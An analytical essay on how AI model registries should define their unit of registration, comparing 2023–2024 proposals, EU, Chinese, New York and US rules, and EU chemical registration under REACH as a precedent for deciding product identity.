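# What should an AI model registry register? Base weights, fine-tunes, systems or capabilities, and the lessons of chemical registration

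## What is an AI model registry, and what could one entry stand for?

An AI model registry is a government database in which developers must enter certain AI models, usually before public release. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, found that entries usually cover a model's purpose, computational size and algorithmic features, and sometimes test results and a risk assessment. Programmers also use the phrase for unrelated private software in which a team stores its trained models and compares training runs.

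It is fairly obvious what one entry in a register of companies stands for. This is harder to decide for AI models, because developers copy, retrain, shrink and combine them, and most people only use a model as part of a product that contains much else. Whoever designs the register must therefore choose a unit of registration, which is the kind of thing a single entry stands for, and an identity criterion, which is the rule for when two things share an entry and when a changed thing needs a new one. Lawmakers have already made both choices in existing AI laws, in different ways, and chemical regulators had to make them for solvents, paints and plant extracts well before anyone proposed a register of AI models.

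### From weights to product

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on neural networks, which consist of many connected nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

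The developer then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on additional data, usually with far less computation. Fine-tuning can matter more than the amount of computation suggests. The base version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, only continued whatever text a user typed, and fine-tuning on human feedback enabled it to hold a conversation.

The public uses deployed systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent boundary between models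 and systems. It proposes that a model is its trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them, and that everything else belongs to the system. On that definition, a standing instruction placed before every conversation and a database the model searches both belong to the system. An adapter, a small set of extra trained weights attached to a frozen base model, is part of the model, even if somebody trained it much later. Filters that screen out harmful requests could belong to either, depending on whether they contain trained parameters of their own.

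A derivative is any model made from another, and the record of which model came from which is called lineage. Besides fine-tuning, a developer can merge the weights of several models, compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or distil it, which means training a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing one. Distillation does not require access to the original weights, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Derivatives also differ in purpose. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) separates task specialisation, which gives up breadth for accuracy in one domain, from capability extension, which adds new languages, subjects or kinds of input. A register that treats all fine-tuning alike would not distinguish a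 model tuned to sort invoices from one newly trained to interpret protein sequences.

Finally, a capability is something a model or system can do, as shown by a test. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a capability holds "in specific conditions". For example, the same weights may pass a test with a web browser and fail it without one.

One entry could therefore stand for base weights, for each fine-tuned model, for a deployed system, for a capability, or simply for the developer.

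### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The case for a national registry of large AI models dates from July 2023, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the commentary *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly objected that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They proposed a threshold based on size and capabilities, set just above GPT-4, which had been released that year. Developers of models above that threshold would confidentially tell the government about their models' size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services. Registration would impose no other safety duties, at least at first.

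Their example was "the next iteration of GPT-4", which under the rule nobody could lawfully use until it was registered. They did not say what makes something the next iteration, which a short commentary hardly needed to do but a statute would have to.

Hadfield returned to the idea a year later with researchers from Convergence Analysis. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, filled in most of the design. A developer would have to register a model before public deployment if it passed any one of several thresholds:

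- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the training data came mainly from a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or if the model had demonstrably made work in that field easier.

McKernon and colleagues chose these numbers to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. An entry would give the developer's legal identity and contact details, the model's size and openness, its training compute (including fine-tuning), the amount and type of its training data, and a high-level description of its architecture. It would also cover security measures, the results of any evaluations the developer had run, the model's main uses, and how the developer monitors it after release.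 Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues deliberately left out licensing and mandatory safety standards because they judged the science of evaluating models too immature to support them.

They would fine developers who failed to register, but they expected most of the pressure to come from customers. They would bar third parties from using an unregistered model if it was large enough to need registration. As precedents, they cite the rules that banks must verify who their customers are and that pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote the prescription. A public, searchable list would give each registered model a unique identifier, and the developer would receive a digital certificate to show to clients. They thought the scheme would work best between businesses, since prosecuting individual chatbot users would waste public money.

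The mechanism is clever, but it depends heavily on the identity criterion. A pharmacist can read the name on a prescription. A company that rents a model over the internet can likewise check the product name against the list, but with only that name and some outputs to go on, it has little way to confirm that the model is still the one the developer registered in March.

McKernon and colleagues recognised the problem that models change. OpenAI's GPT-3 was eight models at publication, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and by 2024 at least fifty models were grouped under that name. The researchers proposed letting developers register a "family" and add new "versions" to it. A version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by some margin (they suggest 20 per cent) in size, compute, training data or a specified dangerous capability.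 Otherwise the developer would need to submit only the version's name. A model deployed more than two years after the first registration would have to start a new family.

### What officials would use a register for

The right unit depends on what officials want to do with the register, and the advocates have several uses in mind.

The most modest purpose of a registry is to let governments see what models exist, who is building the largest ones and how fast the frontier is moving. Registering each base model works well for this, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and few organisations can do it. If a government mostly wants someone to call in an emergency, one entry per developer would be enough and would cost even less.

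Tracing incidents requires more detailed entries. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the underlying model because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. A register of base models would have led an investigator to the wrong company. Investigators need an entry for the deployed system, preferably with a record of which model version it was running at the time of the incident.

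Controlling release is another possible purpose of a registry. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that US Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. To use that power, officials would have to judge what a model can do, so for this purpose its capabilities matter more than the identity of a particular file. McKernon and colleagues thought capability tests would be the best trigger for registration, but used compute, data and size instead because the tests available in 2024 were not good enough.

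A registry could also support recalls. Convergence Analysis lists "the potential disabling of non-compliant or risky models" among its possible uses. Registering only the deployed system would not be enough for this. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred ChatGPT from operating in Italy because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind it. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not reach it. A recall has to cover every copy and derivative of the weights, which requires lineage records. Anyone can download open weights, so even with good records officials may learn only how many copies are out of reach.

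A register can hold more than one kind of record, but it has to choose which kind gets a number. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews the older literature on registers of algorithms in public administration, where researchers have debated the same question under the name "unit of disclosure". One study it cites calls this "inherently a political choice", which seems right. An agency that numbers base models has chosen to monitor the most advanced models, and will be poorly placed to handle a complaint about an app.

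### Same or different?

The question "Is this the same model?" can be about two models that exist now, or about one model before and after somebody changes it. Philosophers call the first synchronic identity and the second diachronic identity. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) works through an example of each.

Ferrario illustrates change over time with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and alters the explanations that doctors see. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable. The provider says it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is a new one that needs a full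 reassessment.

The example of whether two systems are the same at a given time is a tender for face recognition at two airports. The vendor offers systems A and B, which are built on the same open-source models and went through identical tests, but A is faster and costs much more. The authorities say that A and B are the same product because speed makes no difference to people in a queue, and that A's higher price therefore buys nothing. The vendor says they are different products.

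The two questions soon overlap. The hospital's provider has licensed its system to twelve institutions. If the engineers at one of them can alter their copy, after a few months somebody has to decide whether a fault found there also counts against the other eleven copies.

Ferrario counts two systems as the same if they have the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same level of performance against those requirements. This criterion reflects why people care about sameness in these disputes, but it looks too strict for a register because almost any retraining shifts performance a little. Ferrario does allow for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, so the criterion's strictness depends largely on how broadly providers write those plans.

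Any identity criterion can go wrong in two ways. One is to group different things together, so that facts about one are credited to another. For example, researchers easily removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 by fine-tuning it, producing a version called BadLlama. If the two shared an entry, its safety results would be false for one of them. The 20 per cent rule in the 2024 proposal seems vulnerable to this error, because removing safety training adds almost nothing to size, compute or data. Only the capability measure could detect the change, and according to the proposal itself, reliable capability tests did not yet exist.

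The opposite error is splitting, which means giving similar things separate entries. Peljto and colleagues relay an observation that the same application sometimes appears under different names or with conflicting descriptions across Germany's several public AI platforms. Anyone counting systems there will count too many, and a warning attached to one name won't reach people who look up the other.

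Making the criterion finer reduces lumping but increases splitting, so no setting avoids both. Developers will also have preferences about how models are grouped. McKernon and colleagues expected companies to put every new model into one family to save paperwork, and proposed that every model in a family carry the strictest obligations that apply to any member. That rule would give a company some reason to keep a harmless model out of a family with a dangerous one.

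### Evasion, burden and enforcement

This section compares the candidate units using three tests. The evasion test is how easily a developer can keep a product off the register, or move it out of a troublesome entry, while the product goes on doing the same job. The family rule shows how much this can depend on drafting. Read literally, it compares each version with the most capable one before it, so a developer could raise training compute by 19 per cent five times in a row, to about 2.4 times the original amount, without owing a full submission until the two-year limit. Hadfield and colleagues saw some value in evasion, because companies that dodge a simple requirement mark themselves out for closer scrutiny. But this works only if the rule is clear, because a vague identity criterion makes it hard to tell an evader from an honest developer who read the rule differently.

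Burden is the number of entries multiplied by the work each one takes, both for the developers who write them and the officials who read them. To limit this burden, McKernon and colleagues preferred updates twice a year to the quarterly reports the US Commerce Department was considering in 2024. They also worried about what would happen once start-ups began to cross the thresholds.

A registry is enforceable if an official can establish which entry a given product belongs to and whether that entry is true. Sun and colleagues set a similar standard for legal definitions, which should rest on features that somebody can observe or document and that a non-specialist can apply. Plenty of useful information doesn't meet this standard. McKernon and colleagues, for instance, wanted developers to describe their model's architecture, but admitted that regulators would find the descriptions hard to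 verify and that developers would have an incentive to keep them vague.

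## What do AI registers and filing rules record today?

Today's government registers differ greatly from the one Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would have listed each very large model. The European Union is setting up a database of AI systems, selected by what people use them for. China lists generative AI services offered to the public, and New York is about to list companies. The EU also requires developers to report very large models to the European Commission, which is closer to the 2023 proposal, but these reports do not go into the database.

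### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates systems mainly by use. Its Annex III lists the uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as grading students, screening job applicants, scoring credit and assessing asylum claims. Article 49 requires the provider of a system meant for one of these uses to register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name or trademark.

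*AICat* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) examines the registration rules in detail to design a machine-readable format for the database. Providers of high-risk systems must register, and public authorities that use those systems must make their own entries. A provider must also register if its system falls under Annex III but it has concluded that the system poses no significant risk. Article 71 makes the Commission responsible for the database and requires most of it to be public and easy to navigate. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section, and systems that help run critical infrastructure go into national registers.

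Annex III also covers the triage of emergency patients, so the hospital system in Ferrario's example would need an entry. Its provider would register the product once, even though twelve institutions license it, and any public authorities among the twelve would each register their own use. The nightly retraining would need a new entry only if it counted as a "substantial modification". The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this roughly as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

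Annex VIII requires a provider to give its name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, and a brief description of the data the system uses and how it works. The provider must also state whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled, and in which countries. A public authority's entry must link to the provider's entry for the same system.

The form has no field for the model inside the system. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that providers need not submit anything about the models they build on, general-purpose or otherwise. Their own format adds such fields, including the model's release date and licence, drawn from Annex XII, which lists what the maker of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it. A provider will therefore usually know which model it is using and could name it in a minute.

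The omission limits what officials can do with the database. Suppose investigators find that a recruitment tool marks down applicants with foreign names, and trace the fault to the rented language model it runs on. They cannot search the database for other recruitment tools built on that model, because it links a job centre to the tool it uses but not to the model underneath. They can demand technical documentation from individual providers, but they would have to guess which ones to approach.

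### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk duties. Theducties for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, moved to 2 August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

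Providers probably have nothing to register until December 2027, when the rules that classify a system as high-risk begin to apply. Those rules are in Section 1 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the new dates cover only Sections 1 to 3. The duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5, so read literally it has applied since August 2026.

Systems already on the market by the deadline get a further exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay out of the database for years if its maker can argue that each update leaves it the same tool. The identity criterion determines whether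 these older systems are registered at all.

The amendment also changed the rules for systems whose providers judge them not high-risk. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for these systems. The final regulation keeps it, on the ground that it "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removes two of the nine items on the form: the summary of the provider's reasons for its judgement and the list of countries where the system is available. An entry still states which exemption the provider relies on, for instance that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still write down its reasoning, and national authorities can request it.

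Keeping even this minimal entry was probably right. The provider alone decides whether a system is exempt, so without an entry officials might never learn of one that was wrongly exempted. But because the entry no longer gives the provider's reasons, officials will need more time to identify suspicious cases. Journalists and researchers, who have no right to see the full assessment, will be able to do little more than count the entries.

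### The EU's separate duty to report very large models

The AI Act has different rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If training one took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act treats it as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. That threshold is a tenth of the main one McKernon and colleagues propose. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the Commission can receive a notification before training ends.

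The provider must supply information showing that the model meets the threshold. It may also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. Someone who modifies another company's model may also have to notify, and Commission guidelines set the usual test at one third of the original training compute.

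Article 52 also obliges the Commission to publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether any such list has appeared yet. Until one does, a company that rents a model has no official way to check whether its provider has filed a notification, and the customer pressure that McKernon and colleagues were counting on cannot build up.

The EU therefore has records of systems and records of models, but no rule that connects them. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company, or another in its corporate group, also made the general-purpose model underneath. For a chatbot from one of the large laboratories, a single office will usually be able to see both records. A reference from one record to the other would help most when the supervisors differ. For example, if a small firm builds a recruitment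 tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool while the Commission supervises the model.

### China's filings

China has required companies to file algorithms since March 2022, when its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. The rules cover news feeds, short-video suggestions, search rankings and shopping recommendations. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law-firm survey of Chinese AI regulation, explains that a company must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which broadly means that it could shape public debate or move people to act together. The company must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch, and update the entry within ten working days if any of these change.

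Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023 and extended algorithm filing to generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people. They apply to both the company that offers the service and the company that supplies the technology, so one dubbing app can lead to two filings about much the same software.

Later in 2023 the government added a separate procedure for generative AI services offered to the public, with the same condition about public opinion and social mobilisation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), providers apply through their local cyberspace office and receive either a filing or a registration. A company with its own model needs a filing, which the national regulator completes. Filing is the more demanding route, and under a 2024 technical standard companies were to prepare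 a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for checking the model's answers. An application that directly calls a model somebody else has already filed needs only a registration, which the local office handles.

The latest official figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or features had completed registration. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, filings grew by about two thirds and registrations more than doubled. The pace picked up during the year, from 48 new filings and 46 new registrations in January and February to 133 and 224 in September and October.

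Registrations will probably overtake filings before long, since many more companies can build on a model than can train one. A two-level register should produce roughly this pattern. The model's developer does most of the testing, and the hundreds of companies that build on the model have less to do.

The notice also requires applications already in operation to display which filed or registered service they use, including the model's name and number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. This is the only rule discussed here that lets an ordinary user trace a product to an official entry for the model behind it. Companies also benefit from naming a model that is already on file, because doing so gets them the easier procedure. In the EU, a provider gains nothing by disclosing which model it uses.

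The scheme has two weaknesses. An inspector can easily check that an app displays a number, but will find it much harder to check that the app's answers come from the model with that number. Companies also have an incentive to play down their own changes, because the easier procedure is open to applications that "directly" call a filed model and the notice does not define "directly". A company that has heavily fine-tuned a filed model would save a good deal of work by describing its product as a direct call.

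It is also hard to tell exactly what one Chinese entry stands for. The official totals count services, but the label that an app must display gives the name of a model. The difference matters when a service uses more than one model or changes its model. Only one service's filing details changed in September and October, although Chinese developers release new versions far more often than that. Either a new version normally inherits the old entry, or companies are not reporting their updates. Both would make the register less useful for tracing a fault to a particular version.

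### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. Only "large frontier developers" have to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that these are developers of frontier models that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

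New York opened an online portal on 10 November 2026 for developers covered by the RAISE Act, who must register by the day the Act takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new office within the Department of Financial Services runs the portal. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week after the portal opened and was still hiring staff for the unit.

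The contents of an entry are in the section of the law titled New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. In it the company must give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
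- its owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, now or in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one only holders of 50 per cent or more;
- three people whom officials can contact.

None of these items concerns a model. A company could release five new frontier models in a year and its statement would still be accurate. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something it reported changes materially or a frontier model gets a new owner. The ownership condition is odd because the listed items do not include the company's models, so officials could not tell from the statement that one had a new owner. The new office can require further information and may already do so, but outsiders cannot see the form because the portal is behind a login.

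The public will get a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. A company that fails to file, or files false information and doesn't correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would be $365,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The larger fines of $1 million and $3 million are for other failures, such as not reporting a serious incident. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state can also bring enforcement actions over registration, but that a spokesperson would not say what these might be. The embarrassment of being absent from a short public list may give companies a stronger reason to file than the fine does.

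The law does cover individual models outside the register. Developers must publish a transparency report on each frontier model, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California require identical reports. In California, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. New York therefore also needs a rule for telling models apart, but it applies that rule to documents on company websites, not to the register.

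### Developers or models?

There is a serious argument for New York's choice. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the companies that develop it, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research and development. They argued that training compute has become a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Newer models owe much of their ability to extra computation while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

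They also argued that many of the risks come from the company as a whole. A laboratory may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and its security may be too weak to stop someone stealing the weights. A rule triggered by a model's release would miss much of this, but a rule that applies to the company could cover it and would leave small firms and academics alone. Financial regulators already supervise institutions as well as individual products. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a review of the California, New York and Illinois laws, is sympathetic to a similar idea and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

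The developer is clearly the least burdensome unit to register, since very few companies meet New York's conditions and each files a short form. Enforcement is also fairly easy, because courts and tax offices already know how to establish that a company exists and who owns it, and nobody has to decide whether an update produced a new model.

Evasion is a bigger problem. A company might try to move its model development into a small subsidiary, so New York counts the revenue of affiliates. But a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would have no revenue. It could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP without registering, although it would still have to report serious incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that laboratory, but neither their test nor New York's revenue test would cover a small company that cheaply makes a capable model by distilling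 or fine-tuning somebody else's.

The best reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan, however, is that a register of developers is little help in tracing incidents or recalling a model once its weights have left the company. An official can call the developer using one of the three telephone numbers listed with its address, but the developer may not know who has built its open weights into a product.

This reply doesn't refute most of their case, which was about who should carry the legal duties. A state can impose duties on a company and still require it to list its models. New York's office seems able to require such a list without a new law, since it decides what the disclosure statement must contain. Listing model names and release dates would add very little work for companies that already publish a report on each model.

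### Pre-release access in the US and export registration in China

The US federal government has no register of AI models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

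The unit here is the model before release, as in the 2023 proposal, which again raises the question of when an improved version counts as a new model. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how it treats new versions.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Whether a model's weights require registration can therefore depend on whether they leave the country. Each entry records a transfer of technology, so one model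 could have several entries or none.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Unit of registration | What triggers a new entry | Public access | Does an entry point to a base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database | Deployed system, defined by its intended use | A new system for an Annex III use, or a substantial modification | Mostly public; closed section for policing, migration and border control | No |
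| EU notification of large models | General-purpose model | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The Act requires a public list; unclear whether one exists | The notified model is often itself the base model |
| China, algorithm filing | Algorithm in a company's service | Launch of a covered service; later changes update the entry | Public | Not as a rule |
| China, generative AI filing | Public service, listed with a model name | A new service with its own model | Public | It names the service's model, which may derive from another |
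| China, application registration | Application or feature | A new application that directly calls a filed model | The app must display the model's name and number | Yes, to the filed model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | First filing; renewal every two years, on a material change, or when a frontier model changes owner | Names of companies that have filed | No, unless the office requires it |
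| US pre-release framework | Model before release | Not public | None | Not public |
| China, draft export rules | Export of a listed technology | A new export | Unclear | Unclear |

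## How does chemical law decide whether two products are the same substance?

Officials have had few hard cases to decide under the new AI rules described above, but European chemical regulators have been deciding such cases since the early 1980s. Their current rules come from REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a 2006 EU regulation. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). To register, the company must collect or produce data on the substance's hazards, assess the risks and recommend ways to control them. It may not make or import the substance in those quantities until it has a registration number.

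### Substances, mixtures and joint registration

Companies register substances and cannot register the mixtures they blend from them. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) defines a mixture as a blend of substances in measured proportions that does not result from a chemical reaction, and gives paints, varnishes and inks as typical examples. A paint company that buys registered pigments and solvents within the EU and blends them has nothing to register. If it imports finished paint, it must register each substance in the paint that reaches one tonne a year. Registering substances rather than paints saves a great deal of work, because every shade of paint would need its own entry.

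In law, a "substance" is an element or compound as it leaves the manufacturing process, including impurities and any stabiliser it needs, but excluding solvent that the maker could remove without changing or destabilising it. ECHA's *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2023) gives the example of diethyl peroxydicarbonate, an explosive compound that its maker produces dissolved in isododecane. Removing all the isododecane would be dangerous, so it counts as a stabiliser and is part of the substance.

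Whether a product is a substance or a mixture can depend on how a company made it, so two chemically identical liquids could be classified differently. Difluorobenzene, for example, has three isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different positions. If one reaction produces all three together, ECHA treats the result as a single substance. If a company makes each isomer separately and then blends them, the result is a mixture and the company registers three substances.

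When several companies make the same substance, they must register it jointly. A lead registrant submits the hazard data for all of them, and each company separately reports the composition of what it makes. Lawmakers wanted this to cut costs and reduce testing on animals. A company can opt out of some of the shared data if, for example, sharing would reveal trade secrets or cost it too much. The identity criterion therefore determines which competitors a company has to negotiate with and whose test results it can use.

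Under REACH, each legal entity registers separately and counts only its own tonnage, even within a corporate group. A group could in principle stay off the register by keeping each subsidiary below one tonne, though it would have little to gain at that scale. New York's AI register, by contrast, adds up the revenue of affiliates.

### The 80 per cent rule

If chemists can fully describe what is in a product, identifying it is mostly arithmetic. ECHA applies two rules, with percentages by weight:

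- **One main constituent.** If one constituent makes up at least 80 per cent, the substance takes its name, and the rest counts as impurities, apart from any stabiliser. A product with 91 per cent m-xylene and 5 per cent o-xylene (two isomers of a common solvent) is simply m-xylene.
- **Several main constituents.** If more than one constituent makes up at least 10 per cent but less than 80 per cent, the product is a multi-constituent substance and takes its name from all of them. A product with 50 per cent m-xylene and 45 per cent o-xylene is a "reaction mass of m-xylene and o-xylene".

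Two companies have the same substance if their products have the same main constituents, whatever the grade. At an ECHA workshop, Kristof Seubert of Germany's Federal Office for Chemicals gave the example of two manufacturers of 2-chlorotoluene whose products are 87 and 99 per cent pure (Seubert 2014, *From substance identification to experiences from SID checks*). They belong in the same joint registration. The rule is stricter for multi-constituent substances, whose lists of main constituents must match exactly. A substance consisting of A, B and C differs from one consisting of only A and B, and registering the combination does not cover A on its own.

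Some cases need further conventions. Copper sulphate is the same substance with or without water in its crystals, but sodium benzoate and potassium benzoate are different substances. Graphite and diamond are both carbon, so companies must also describe their crystal structure. Some of these conventions look arbitrary, but they let chemists working independently reach the same answer.

The percentages are hard to apply when the share of a product's main constituent varies around 80 per cent. *Key substance identity concepts and dossier preparation*, an undated ECHA training presentation by Uphoff and Martin Aparicio, shows a product with 75 to 85 per cent toluene and 15 to 25 per cent benzene. A question mark beside it leaves open whether it is a "reaction mass of toluene and benzene", but the 2023 guidance settles a very similar case. The drug ingredient zolimidine is manufactured at a purity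 of 74 to 86 per cent, with some imidazole, and ECHA recommends using the typical concentration to decide. A product with typically 85 per cent zolimidine counts as zolimidine, while one with typically 77 per cent zolimidine and 11 per cent imidazole counts as a reaction mass of the two.

On that approach, a product that typically contains 82 per cent toluene is toluene, and one that typically contains 78 per cent is a reaction mass of benzene and toluene. Either way the company must justify its choice, because the product's range crosses the threshold. The company could also argue for calling the product a reaction mass if the benzene is important to how it works. A shift of four percentage points could move the product from one group of registrants to another.

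After the shift, the company would still have to disclose the benzene, which causes cancer. Registrants must normally identify every impurity present at 1 per cent or more, and must identify any impurity that affects the hazard classification, whatever its concentration. But the usual hazard data on toluene would poorly describe a product that is nearly a fifth benzene.

ECHA describes the percentages as guidance and accepts departures from them if a company has "a robust justification". In one of its worked examples, the maker of a perfume ingredient, Fragrance AH, sells three grades, in which the main constituent makes up 80–85, 65–75 and 50–60 per cent. Applied strictly, the rules would make the 80–85 per cent grade a different substance from the other two. ECHA is willing to put all three in one entry because they have similar uses and physical properties and the same hazard classification,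 and the test data cover the full range. It adds that the maker might still need at least two registrations on a formal reading.

The agency is less flexible when a company could avoid work by choosing how to register. REACH requires more data at higher tonnages, so a company could reduce the data it must supply by splitting one product across several entries. ECHA sometimes allows companies to register the constituents of a multi-constituent substance individually. A company making 1,200 tonnes a year of a product that is half C and half D could then file two registrations of 600 tonnes each. But ECHA says both must meet the data requirements for more than 1,000 tonnes. An AI register with a compute threshold would need a similar rule if developers could split one training effort across two entries.

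### Substances of variable composition

The 80 per cent rule does not work for some products. Lavender oil contains many compounds, and their proportions change with the plants and the harvest. Many products of oil refineries and smelters are also complex and variable. REACH calls all of these UVCBs, which stands for substances of unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products or biological materials. Nicolas (2014), in *Substance sameness*, put them at 15 per cent of registered substances. A study for the European Commission found that over 22 per cent of registered substances were "complex" in January 2014, most of them UVCBs.

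A company must still describe the composition of a UVCB substance as far as it can. Skowron (2023), in *Setting the scene*, told an oil-industry workshop that the company must now name every constituent that makes up at least 10 per cent of the substance, along with any others it knows of, and describe the remainder in groups. But the company can't distinguish main constituents from impurities, so ECHA tells companies in a training presentation to report the purity of a UVCB substance as 100 per cent.

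Because composition is not enough, the company adds the source and the process. For biological materials, the source is the species and, if relevant, the part of the organism. For reaction products, it is the starting materials. The process is either a type of chemical reaction or a refining step such as distillation. The resulting names can be long, such as "Lavender, Lavandula latifolia, ext., sulfurized, palladium salt" in the EU's older inventory of chemicals.

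Identifying a UVCB substance by its source and process makes it harder to change how the product is made. ECHA warns that "any significant change of source or process" would probably create a different substance that needs its own registration. The maker of a multi-constituent substance, by contrast, can switch suppliers or use a different reaction, as long as the composition stays within the registered range. A company that can describe its product's composition precisely therefore gains some freedom to change its methods.

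The comparisons are also strict in other ways. Diglycerides (a type of fat) from sunflower oil and from soya oil are different substances. Amines with carbon chains of 12 to 18 atoms are a different substance from those with chains of 12 to 14, although the wider range includes the narrower one. Rapeseed oil contains erucic acid, but a company that isolates the acid has a new substance.

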